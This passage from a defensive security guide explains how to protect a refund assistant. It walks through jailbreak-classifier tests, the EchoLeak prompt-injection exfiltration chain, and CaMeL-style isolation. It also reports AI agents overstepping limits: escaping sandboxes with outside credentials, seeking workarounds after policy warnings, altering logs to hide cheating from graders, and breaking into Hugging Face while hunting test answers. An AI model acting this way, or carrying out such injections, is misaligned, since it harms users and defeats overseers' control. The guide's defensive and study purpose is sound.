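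The Anthropic researchers responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads the request together with the answer as it appears. They counted an attack as serious if it got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers found 2 serious attacks in 226,000 attempts against it, compared with 13 in 695,000 against separate filters on requests and answers. The new classifier needed about 50% more computing.

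Disguising a request also makes the model's answers worse. Two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's score on hard science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. The gap worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that harms the answers less.

A filter on internal activity, known as a probe, is cheap because it reuses numbers the model has already calculated. At each token it multiplies those numbers, a, by learned weights, w, and adds a constant:

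score = w · a + b

For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. But each model needs its own probe because the patterns differ between models, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The hypothetical firm can't put a probe on the model it rents.

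In higher-risk uses, OpenAI's probes pause the text being sent to the user if the model's internal activity suggests that harmful text is coming. A second check reviews the content during the pause. If the content is harmless, the answer continues, so a false alarm only briefly delays an honest user.

The firm's answers to shoppers are only a few sentences long, so it can hold each one until a filter has checked the whole answer. Few shoppers would mind an extra half second. Refunds should wait for the check too, so that the firm can catch fraud before it sends the money.

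### Training a filter from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that Anthropic's later filters build on. The researchers started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of forbidden and permitted content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list included purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list included explaining high-school chemistry. A model without safety training then wrote requests in each category, with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers varied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques. They mixed in ordinary harmless requests to reduce false alarms, then trained the classifier on the labeled results.

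The firm could write similar lists for its own filter. It might forbid asking for another shopper's address or posing as shop staff to get a larger refund. The permitted list should include harmless messages that look suspicious, such as angry complaints or questions about a gift that someone else ordered.

Companies can correct this kind of filter by rewriting its rules. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the filter blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model. Anthropic then rewrote the filter's constitution, the rules it is trained on, to describe harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier. This cut the number of biology requests going to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker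 model.

Filters on streamed answers are harder to train because each training example has one label for the whole conversation, but the filter has to estimate the probability of harm at every token. A harmful conversation and a harmless one may begin with the same ten sentences, and ordinary training would push the filter toward an estimate of 50% on those sentences.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by averaging the probe's score over 16 tokens and weighting the error at each position in proportion to e^z, where z is the averaged score. A position with a score of 3 counts about 20 times as much as one with a score of 0, and one with a score of −3 counts about a twentieth as much. The probe can therefore score the shared opening as harmless with almost no penalty. Confident false alarms are penalized heavily, which is appropriate because a single one can end the answer.

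### Why a cheap check comes first

A provider can save a lot of computing by running a cheap check on everything and a stronger one only on what the first check flags. If the first check costs c₁, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share p of the traffic, then:

average cost = c₁ + p × c₂

In one of Anthropic's systems, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second uses 1 unit of compute per request, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The final version starts with a probe that uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, so the average falls to about 0.055 units. That is roughly an eighth of the earlier average, which matches the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

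Many false alarms are acceptable in the first check because each one only leads to a closer look. The second check works best if it makes different mistakes from the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier agreed less often than two separate classifiers, and that combining their scores caught more attacks than either alone.

### From the 2025 prototype to the 2026 version

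The best-known results from Sharma and colleagues' 2025 tests come from two different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking a prototype that was far too strict to sell, while the version customers could have used was tested only against automated attacks.

| System | Test | Attacks that worked | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2025 | About 183 active testers, over 3,000 hours, ten forbidden questions | None got half the detail of an unprotected model on all ten | About 44% | More than the second version |
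| Second version, 2025 | 5,681 automated attacks unlike those in training | Under 5%, compared with 86% without filters | An extra 0.38 percentage points | 23.7% on top of the model's own |
| Final version, 2026 | About 1,736 hours, 198,000 attempts, eight forbidden questions | One serious attack; none got half the detail on all eight | 0.05% | 3.5% of what the older filters used |

Filters helped much more than safety training in the 2025 tests. On a sample of the testers' prompts, safety training reduced the attack success rate only from about 16% to 14%. Adding a filter on requests lowered it to 2%, and also filtering answers lowered it to 0.5%.

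The 2026 version is clearly cheaper, but the evidence that it is harder to break is weaker than it looks. If it were as easy to break as the older filters, testers would find about 3.7 serious attacks in 198,000 attempts on average, but would still find one or none about 12% of the time.

The improvement in refusals is also smaller than it looks in the table. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older filters for comparison, the rebuilt filters refused 0.073% of traffic, not 0.38%. At the final version's rate, the firm's 500,000 daily requests would produce 250 refusals. The real number would probably be much lower, because questions about kettles rarely resemble requests for help making nerve gas.

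### Testing against people who adapt

Attackers who adapt to a published filter do far better than fixed test sets suggest. Testers therefore need to know what the filter blocked so they can change their approach and try again. Fixed sets are still useful for checking that an update hasn't reopened an old weakness.

An attacker is more likely to get past a filter with more attempts. If a filter stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). In one of its tests, OpenAI therefore counts Astra as successful only if it resists every attempt the attacker is allowed.

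Test results also depend on the testers' skill. Participants in Anthropic's bounty program tested an intermediate version of the 2026 system and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on most questions in a field. Experts outside the program found some, but needed considerable effort and automated tools.

The September 2026 system cards report both fixed and adaptive tests. The biosecurity group SecureBio ran a fixed set of biology requests against Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1% for Sol.

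Four private testing companies also attacked Astra and were told which safeguard had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own testers, who could read the model's hidden reasoning and the filters' policies, did find new ones, and OpenAI added protections against them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes similar tests of its cybersecurity filters. An automated attacker from the company Gray Swan got useful answers to only 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use questions. Testers at another company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours on the model and never got a working attack program from it alone. In ten sessions, they split the job into requests that Anthropic's rules allow, and in four of those they got a working program by using a weaker model for the critical parts.

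Each request was acceptable by itself, so a better classifier wouldn't help much. A provider would have to connect separate conversations to notice the plan, and it still couldn't see what the tester did with another company's model.

The firm should test its own assistant as well as read these results. With the extra filters off and no system instructions, Fable 5.1 responded safely to 94.67% of harmful test requests. With the instructions Anthropic uses in its own chat product, it responded safely to 99.53%. The firm writes its own instructions, so neither figure applies to its assistant.

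Testers should also attack the complete product, because the software around a good classifier can be faulty. During the 2025 bounty program, an implementation error let users receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until Sharma and colleagues traced it to this error.

Providers concentrate on universal jailbreaks because building a weapon takes many steps. If someone has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is about 0.6%. A dishonest shopper seeking a $100 refund from a firm's AI system needs only one success, so the firm should measure how many attempts the first wrongful refund takes.

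### When most alarms are false

Even a good filter is usually wrong when it flags something, because malicious requests are so rare. Suppose 50 of the firm's 500,000 daily requests are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

malicious requests flagged = 50 × 0.95 = 47.5

innocent requests flagged = 499,950 × 0.001 ≈ 500

share of flags that are right = 47.5 ÷ 547.5 ≈ 8.7%

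Fewer than one in eleven flagged requests is malicious. Catching all 50 malicious requests would raise that share only to 9.1%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 16%.

A second check helps much more. If it confirms 95% of the malicious requests and only 2% of the innocent ones, about 45 malicious and 10 innocent requests remain flagged, so 82% of the flags are right. The firm misses about two more malicious requests a day. But if the second check tends to make the same mistakes as the first, it might confirm 20% of the innocent requests, leaving 100 of them flagged, and only 31% of the flags would be right.

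The firm can also wait until a shopper is flagged twice before acting. If 100,000 shoppers each send five messages a day and false alarms are independent, only about one innocent shopper a day will be flagged twice. The real number will be higher, because someone with an unusual problem tends to describe it the same way each time.

A filter can be worth using even if most of the requests it blocks are innocent. If every malicious request would otherwise win a $100 refund, the single filter saves $4,750 and blocks 500 innocent shoppers each day. It saves the firm money overall as long as wrongly blocking a shopper costs less than $9.50. With the better second check, that limit rises to about $450.

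A milder response than blocking would inconvenience innocent shoppers even less. The assistant could keep answering a flagged shopper's general questions but stop looking up orders, and leave any refund to a person. Most of the 500 innocent shoppers would probably have to wait for a refund, since a filter for refund fraud will mostly flag people asking for one. Even if all 500 wanted refunds, handling them at a minute each would take staff a little over eight hours.

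Anthropic does something similar when it sends flagged requests to a weaker model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that, in its early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no such switch. Up to one session in twenty was therefore affected, which would be a terrible rate of outright refusal but is much easier to accept when the user still gets an answer.

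Providers of the most capable models accept many false alarms because a single miss could be so harmful. In September 2026, OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might stop legitimate work and said it expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. It didn't say how often this would happen, so customers can't estimate the number of false alarms before trying the model.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a "safety margin". *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in June, Amazon researchers found a way past this margin and got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, demonstrate an attack. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same.

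After learning of the report, the US government put export controls on the model. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone from June 12 until July 1. It restored access with a newly trained classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

### What to ask a filter vendor

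The firm should put these questions to any company that sells it a filter, and to its model provider:

- What is the filter meant to stop? Anthropic publishes a detailed list for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers. They are meant to block malware development and allow debugging. They don't cover fraud and scams, and Anthropic doesn't try to stop users from extracting system instructions. The firm can't rely on them for the abuse it's most likely to face.
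- Which interfaces and which text does it cover? OpenAI monitors Astra for unauthorized actions, but not through its Chat Completions API. For some requests through its Responses API, the monitor can send an alert but can't pause the conversation. The firm's own filter also has to cover delivery notes and order records.
- How often does it flag harmless requests like ours? The best way to find out is to run it silently on the firm's own traffic for a day, as Anthropic did for a month with Claude's. A small trial isn't enough. A filter with no false alarms in 1,000 harmless requests could still have a true rate of about 0.3%, or 1,500 a day at the firm.
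- Who attacked it, how many attempts did they get, and did they know what it had blocked? "It stops 99% of jailbreaks" means little without the answers.
- What happens to a flagged request? The firm needs a distinct error message, so that its software can pass the shopper to a person. It should also be able to attach a code for each shopper as well as each shop, which OpenAI's API allows. It shouldn't count on an explanation every time, because OpenAI's privacy commitments sometimes prevent one.
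- How quickly do you fix a reported bypass? Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks. It considers how much an attacker gains, how many tasks the technique works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A vendor could promise a response time for each level.
- Will you warn us before you change the filter? Fable 5's filters became stricter on coding in the summer of 2026 and much looser on biology a few weeks later. A change like that could multiply the firm's false alarms overnight.

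## Limiting what a connected model can read and do

Screening will miss some attacks, so the firm has to decide in advance how much an attacker could read or spend through the assistant. An attacker can use prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text the model reads, such as a delivery note. The best models now resist most of these attacks, but no developer has found a way to rule them out.

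### Why a model may obey text it was only meant to read

Databases have a similar weakness. Suppose a shop's website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types into the search box. A visitor who types database code can get the database to run it. This is called SQL injection, after the language most databases use. A parameterized query prevents this. The website sends the command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately. The database interprets the command before adding the text, so it treats the text as a value even if it looks like code.

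A language model has no such blank, because the firm's instructions, the shopper's message and the delivery note all reach it as one sequence of tokens, and it predicts the next token from the whole sequence. This comparison comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025. David C, the NCSC technical director who wrote it, thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix. In one of the article's examples, a job applicant hides a line of text in a CV and the recruiter's model approves the application.

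Developers can make prompt injection harder by putting outside text between tags, or by training the model to rank its operator's instructions above anything it reads. But the model learns these distinctions through training and sometimes fails to follow them, whereas a database strictly keeps parameters separate from commands. Blocking known phrases is even less effective, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction.

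Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when an outsider tricks it into using rights the outsider doesn't have. They can usually fix the flaw, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable". A company should therefore plan as if an attacker could use the model's tools directly. If the company couldn't tolerate what the attacker might do with them, it probably shouldn't use a language model for that job.

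### How EchoLeak got data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could make it leak confidential material by sending one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack step by step.

The email was worded like an ordinary business request to its recipient, which got it past Microsoft's prompt-injection classifier. It also included a request that Copilot not mention the email in its answer. Nothing happened until the employee asked Copilot about something in the company's files. Copilot then retrieved the email along with the internal documents and followed the hidden instructions. It added sensitive details from the documents to the end of the attacker's web address and put that address in its answer.

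Any request to that address would send the details to the attacker's server, so Microsoft had a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers. The filter caught links written the usual way but missed a format that puts the address on a separate line. The employee would still have had to click the link, so the researchers had Copilot present the address as the location of an image, which the employee's software would try to load automatically.

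The remaining defense was that the software loaded images only from approved addresses, which didn't include the attacker's. But the approved list included a Microsoft Teams service that fetches previews of other web pages. The researchers routed the request through this service and got the data out without requiring a click. An employee might have noticed only a broken image.

Microsoft had started repairs by April and completed them on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published its findings in June, and Microsoft reported no sign that anyone had used the flaw against customers. Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a related flaw that affected ChatGPT's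 Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. The request carrying the stolen data came from the tool's own servers, so the victim's company might have found no trace of it in its logs.

Microsoft could fix the link filter and the approved list, but another attacker might find different gaps. The underlying problem was that Copilot read a stranger's email alongside confidential files, and its answers could trigger a request to an outside server.

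### Narrow tools, the user's rights and no way out

The firm should start by giving each tool the least permission it needs. For example, the refund tool accepts only an order number and a reason from the model. The firm's code then looks up the price, checks that the order hasn't already been refunded, and returns the money to the card used for the purchase. Hidden text can't change the amount or the recipient because the model doesn't choose either. A tool that accepted any database query would be quicker to build, but an attacker could use it to read every table.

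The assistant should also act with the shopper's permissions, not the firm's. When a shopper signs in, the shop's software can attach their identity to every lookup, and the model can't change it. If the model tries to look up another customer's order, the lookup fails, just as it would if the shopper had entered that order number on the shop's website.

Limiting Copilot to the employee's rights didn't prevent EchoLeak, because Copilot could still read everything the employee could. David C therefore recommends a stricter rule, which came out of an online discussion between two developers. When a model processes text from someone, its rights should drop to that person's. A courier can't issue refunds, so a model that has read a courier's note shouldn't be able to either. The firm can follow this rule easily by replacing the note with a fixed code, such as "delivered" or "damaged", which can't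 contain an instruction.

The most dangerous combination is private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. Copilot had all three. The refund assistant needs order records, and shoppers' messages are always untrusted, so the firm should block the ways to send information out. The help window can show answers as plain text, without images, and include only links that the firm's own code has chosen from a short list. The assistant shouldn't be able to send email. If a shopper wants a receipt, ordinary software can send a standard one to the address on the account.

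### Approval and isolation

Some actions need a person's approval, and the firm's code should enforce this. OpenAI tested agents on deliberately tricky office tasks, with and without instructions to get the user's approval before purchases and certain messages. The instructions cut unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra. Because the model can still fail to follow such instructions, the refund code at the invented firm should hold a large payment until a staff member approves it from their own account.

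That person should see the order record and the shopper's own words, because hidden text could have influenced any summary the model wrote. The code should also account for workarounds. In another OpenAI test, Sol ran into an error or a policy warning and looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra. A model that can't refund $30 might try two refunds of $15, so the code has to add up all refunds on the same order.

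Isolation means running the model's actions somewhere they can't affect other systems. The refund assistant doesn't need to run code, so the firm shouldn't give it that ability. If the firm later adds a tool that writes programs to analyze a shop's returns, each program should run in a disposable container with no keys and no network connection.

Isolation is useful even without an attacker, because models sometimes go beyond their task on their own. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to contain them. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios (at least 55), down from 21% for Mythos 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping, so the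 rate in ordinary work should be lower.

### Fixing the plan before the model reads anything

A company can let a model read untrusted text more safely if it has already fixed what may happen next. CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich (2025), does this with two models. The planning model sees the user's request and the available tools, but none of the data. It writes a short program, which for a broken kettle might look like this:

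```
order = look_up(order_number)
damaged = ask_reader("Does this note report damage?", order.note)
if damaged == "yes":
    refund(order)
```

The reading model has no tools. It reads the note and returns "yes" or "no". Ordinary software runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls. If the note contains an instruction to refund ten other orders, that instruction never reaches the planning model, and the reading model can't carry it out.

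Hidden text can still change the reading model's answer. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a plan that searches a channel's messages for Bob's email address and then sends Bob a note about a meeting. An attacker can't add a step to this plan but could plant a false address. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against the company's rules, which might forbid sending messages to an address taken from untrusted text.

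*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks with planted instructions, and completed about as many tasks as other agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues extended the test to groups of agents that call one another. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time against unprotected agents and 0.2% of the time when each agent used CaMeL.

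The remaining attacks exploit the handover between agents. In one demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, which contained a planted instruction, and a coordinating agent passed the summary to a third agent that sent messages. The third agent treated everything it received as its user's request, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues sent instructions and data through separate channels, which reduced the attack success rate to 0.0%.

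This protection makes the system somewhat less useful. CaMeL can't properly handle a request such as "do whatever my manager's email asks", because the planning model would need to read the email to plan the steps. The rules can also block legitimate actions, such as replying to an address in a document. For the multi-agent version, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the loss of usefulness was modest with the strongest models and tended to shrink as models improved.

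CaMeL may also detect a forbidden step only after it has spent time and money on the earlier ones. Nikolaou and colleagues address this by checking the whole plan before it runs. Their software can verify, for example, that no path through the plan sends money to a recipient taken from untrusted text. If it finds such a path, it reports the problem to the planning model and requests a new plan. The software simplifies loops to keep the check manageable, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

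Another problem for the firm is that CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted. It protects users from text written by others, but the firm mainly has to protect its shops from dishonest shoppers, and a shopper who lies about a kettle would get a valid plan. The firm can still use the same idea without a planning model. Its assistant does only a few jobs, so engineers can write a fixed plan for each and have the model choose among them.

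### Connecting tools through the Model Context Protocol

Many companies connect models to tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server is a program that lists its tools and describes them in text the model reads. The company's application then calls the tools on the model's behalf. For example, a shop might run a server that looks up orders.

Authorization is optional under the Model Context Protocol (2025), so an MCP server may accept calls from anyone who can reach it. Servers that communicate over the web and use authorization should follow the protocol's rules for it. Servers that run on the same machine as the application should take their credentials from the environment, usually from environment variables. The malicious LiteLLM packages searched those variables, so the firm should give each local server only the credential it needs.

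When an application requests an access token, it must name the server the token is for, and that server must check that the token was meant for it. The Model Context Protocol (2026) keeps this requirement, which prevents a malicious server from using a token it receives to access another server. The protection works fully only if the login service that issues the tokens supports it, so the firm should test it by sending one shop's token to another shop's server.

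The July 2026 revision also changed how applications identify themselves. Gupta explains in *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* that the older method, in which an application registered itself automatically, is being phased out. Applications now publish a document describing themselves. Login services must also identify themselves in their replies, so an application can check that a reply came from the right service.

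None of this makes the tool's text safe. An authorized server can still return a record containing hidden instructions or put instructions in a tool's description. It could also change a description after the firm has reviewed it. The firm needs only two tools and can write both itself. If it used someone else's server, it should save the descriptions it reviewed and refuse to run the tools if those descriptions change.

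### What the refund assistant could lose in a day

Suppose hidden text in a courier's tracking messages reaches every shop, and the assistant follows it all day. Each of the day's 500,000 requests produces one refund, spread evenly across the 200 shops. To isolate the effect of the limits, assume that the checks on prices and earlier refunds have failed, and that staff reject every fraudulent refund they see. The cap is $1,000 per shop per day, which is twice the normal amount if 1% of requests lead to a refund and the average refund is $20.

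| Rule | Largest loss at one shop | Largest loss at all shops |
|---|---|---|
| $100 per refund, no total limit | $250,000 | $50 million |
| Approval above $20, no total limit | $50,000 | $10 million |
| $1,000 cap per shop | $1,000 | $200,000 |
| $1,000 cap per shop and approval above $20 | $1,000 | $200,000 |

Approval alone still allows a $10 million loss because the attacker can take $20 at a time. The cap is far more effective and holds even if the attacker sends more requests than usual.

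Requiring approval for refunds above $20, in addition to the cap, slows an attacker down but doesn't reduce the largest possible loss. Emptying a shop's allowance takes at least 50 refunds instead of 10, so staff have more time to notice. If 30% of the 5,000 normal daily refunds exceed $20, checking them at a minute each takes 25 staff hours a day, or about three full-time staff. A small firm might reasonably start with the cap and require approval only above $50.

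The cap also has a drawback. If an attacker uses up a shop's allowance, its honest customers have to wait for a person to handle their requests for the rest of the day. That is annoying but much less harmful than having no cap.

### How often attacks succeed now

The figures below come from system cards that Anthropic and OpenAI published in September 2026. Both companies have since released newer models.

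| Test | Model and safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's fixed attacks, 1 attempt | Claude Fable 5.1, no injection safeguards | 0.1% |
| Gray Swan's fixed attacks, 15 attempts | Claude Fable 5.1, no injection safeguards | 1.0% |
| Gray Swan's fixed attacks, 15 attempts | GPT-6 Astra, safeguards on | 8.5% |
| OpenAI's automated attacks, per attempt | GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% |
| Adaptive attacks on coding, per attempt | Claude Fable 5.1, no injection safeguards | 56.87% |
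| Adaptive attacks on coding, per attempt | Claude Fable 5.1 with probes | 12.80% |
| Browser attacks, per attempt | Claude Fable 5.1, no injection safeguards | 2.64% |
| Browser attacks, per attempt | Claude Fable 5.1 with probes and action checks | 0% |

Gray Swan's fixed set contains about 1,800 attacks from public competitions. Some target agents that use tools, as the refund assistant does, and none of these worked against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts.

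Results on a fixed set of attacks depend heavily on which attacks it includes. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in July, attacks from an earlier version of the set had a 2.0% success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts. In September, after Gray Swan had added 670 attacks and nine scenarios, the rate for the same model was 4.8%.

Gray Swan trained the adaptive attacker on the same 40 coding scenarios it was tested on and gave it 200 attempts at each. It succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40, even with probes inspecting the tool results. Anthropic considers this test much harsher than a real attack, since outsiders usually can't practice against the exact system they want to break into.

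The adaptive attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 only when a safety classifier had passed the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. It failed on all 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The classifier was meant to prevent a different kind of harm, but it exposed users to these attacks by switching models. The firm should ask its provider which model might answer when a classifier redirects a request, and turn off refunds whenever a substitute answers.

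Repeated attempts make an attacker more likely to succeed. In a different Gray Swan test in November 2025, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt and 63% of the time within 100 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been about 99%. Some scenarios evidently resist nearly every attack, while others fail after a few attempts, so the firm should look for the weak spots in its own product instead of relying on an average.

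### Better models or firmer limits

Some developers now treat prompt injection mainly as a training problem that they are close to solving. Anthropic's Boris Cherny called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" in a July post quoted by Willison (2026). The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. Companies also find switching to a better model much easier than rebuilding a product around fixed plans.

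A better model can also help with attacks that limits don't prevent. If a plan allows a refund for a damaged kettle, hidden text could cause the model reading it to label an intact kettle as damaged. Rules about data flows can't prevent that error, but a more discerning model or a person might catch it.

Others want limits that hold even when the model fails. Peters-Gill and colleagues object that defenses based on training or filtering give no hard guarantee. David C advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and the adaptive tests support both views.

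The model developers mostly accept this argument. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved. In March 2026 it recommended designing systems to limit the harm a successful attack can do, according to the security vendor Penligent. Anthropic still describes prompt injection as an active area of research and adds classifiers and human testing to its browser agent. The practical disagreement is over how much usefulness to give up for a guarantee.

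How strictly the firm limits the model should depend more on the largest possible loss than on the latest success rate. The limits on refunds and order lookups barely inconvenience honest shoppers, so the firm should keep them no matter how good the model gets. For a separate tool that only summarized public product reviews, with no access to private data and no ability to spend money, a well-trained model would probably be enough protection.

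## Watching the system and responding to an incident

Limits on tools reduce the damage from an attack, but someone still has to notice and stop it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alert about the same kind of test two weeks earlier, and staff had let the test continue. The invented firm therefore needs good logs and people with permission to act on them.

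### What to log

| Record | What it should contain | Attack it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | Shop, key, network address, time | A thief using a shop's key from a new address |
| Model version | The exact model that answered, including any substitute | An injection that worked because a weaker model answered |
| Input | The shopper's message and every document or record the model read | Prompt injection, and which document carried it |
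| Output | The exact answer | Leaked personal data or system instructions |
| Tool call | Tool, order number, amount, result | Lookups of other people's orders, or one refund split into several |
| Filter decision | Score, verdict, filter version | Someone rewording a request until it passes |
| Configuration change | Who changed what, and the old and new values | An intruder raising a refund cap or turning off a check |

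The firm should also number each conversation and attach that number to every record, so that an investigator can follow one message from the gateway to the refund. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) includes such a number among its twelve recommended fields. Another field is the token count, since an unusual count may mean someone is collecting the model's answers in bulk. CoSAI also recommends that companies keep the raw output, because a model may answer differently when an investigator runs the same input again.

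Storage is a minor expense. If the records for each request take up 10 kilobytes, a day's logs come to about 5 gigabytes.

The assistant must not be able to change the logs. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), some models tried to erase or alter their message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its monitors read.

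Most filter alerts are false alarms, so the firm can queue them for someone to read each morning. But some events should never happen, such as a lookup in one shop's conversation that returns another shop's order, or a change to the refund cap that nobody on staff made. A single one of these should wake the engineer on call. Ordinary code can check for them at almost no cost.

### Personal data in the logs

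The more the firm logs, the more personal data it can lose. CoSAI recommends privacy controls for stored prompts and advises companies to set retention goals when they design a system, but it doesn't suggest how long to keep anything. The firm could start by keeping full conversations for 30 days, and tool calls and configuration changes for a year. A two-week limit would be risky, because thieves used METR's stolen key for three weeks. The firm also needs a way to suspend automatic deletion during an incident, or it may delete evidence that staff are still looking for.

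Redaction software can replace names, addresses and card numbers with codes before it stores a conversation. It should give each person their own code and reuse it, so that an investigator can tell whether forty lookups concerned one shopper or forty. Redaction can also remove evidence, such as an attacker's email address in a hidden instruction. The firm should keep an unredacted copy of any suspicious document in a store that few people can open.

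Some business customers forbid their suppliers to store conversations. If 20 of the firm's 200 shops did, the firm would have no stored text for about 50,000 requests a day. It could still screen each message as it passes and, if the contract allows, keep the screening result and the tool calls. If the assistant then leaked another shop's order through one of these 20 shops, the firm could tell from the tool calls which order the assistant had looked up, but not what had made it do so.

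A contract can reduce this problem. The shop could agree to keep its own logs and hand them over during an incident, or let the firm store only the conversations that trigger a serious alert. If a shop refuses both, the firm should give that shop's assistant fewer tools, because the firm couldn't investigate their misuse. The firm should also consider this when it is the customer, because if it forbids its model provider to store anything, the provider will be less able to help it trace an attack.

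### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Between July 11 and 13, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills with some safeguards off, and the agents were looking for the answers to the test. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models or datasets.

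OpenAI had several chances to stop this. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network scanning. Responders traced it to the hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline and made repairs, and the tests resumed on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) fairly describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

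Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data had leaked. On July 19, more than eight days after the agents first took secrets from Hugging Face, an alert led OpenAI to agents attacking its own systems. On July 20, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, which suggested that the two companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI made its role public on July 21.

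In that first notice, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI didn't know about it until Hugging Face published its announcement. OpenAI's later technical report mostly supports Reuters. An OpenAI alert uncovered the attack on its own systems, but three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

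The first notice also left out the agents' use of accounts at four other services, which eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reported on July 30. In KANW's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026), social scientist Hannes Cools objected that OpenAI was blaming its models for a human decision to switch off safeguards. A notice should include such decisions because they are what other companies can most easily avoid repeating.

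Responders were slow to act even after the alert on July 19. It came at 12:03 UTC, and they began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords, from OpenAI's own store.

### What OpenAI changed

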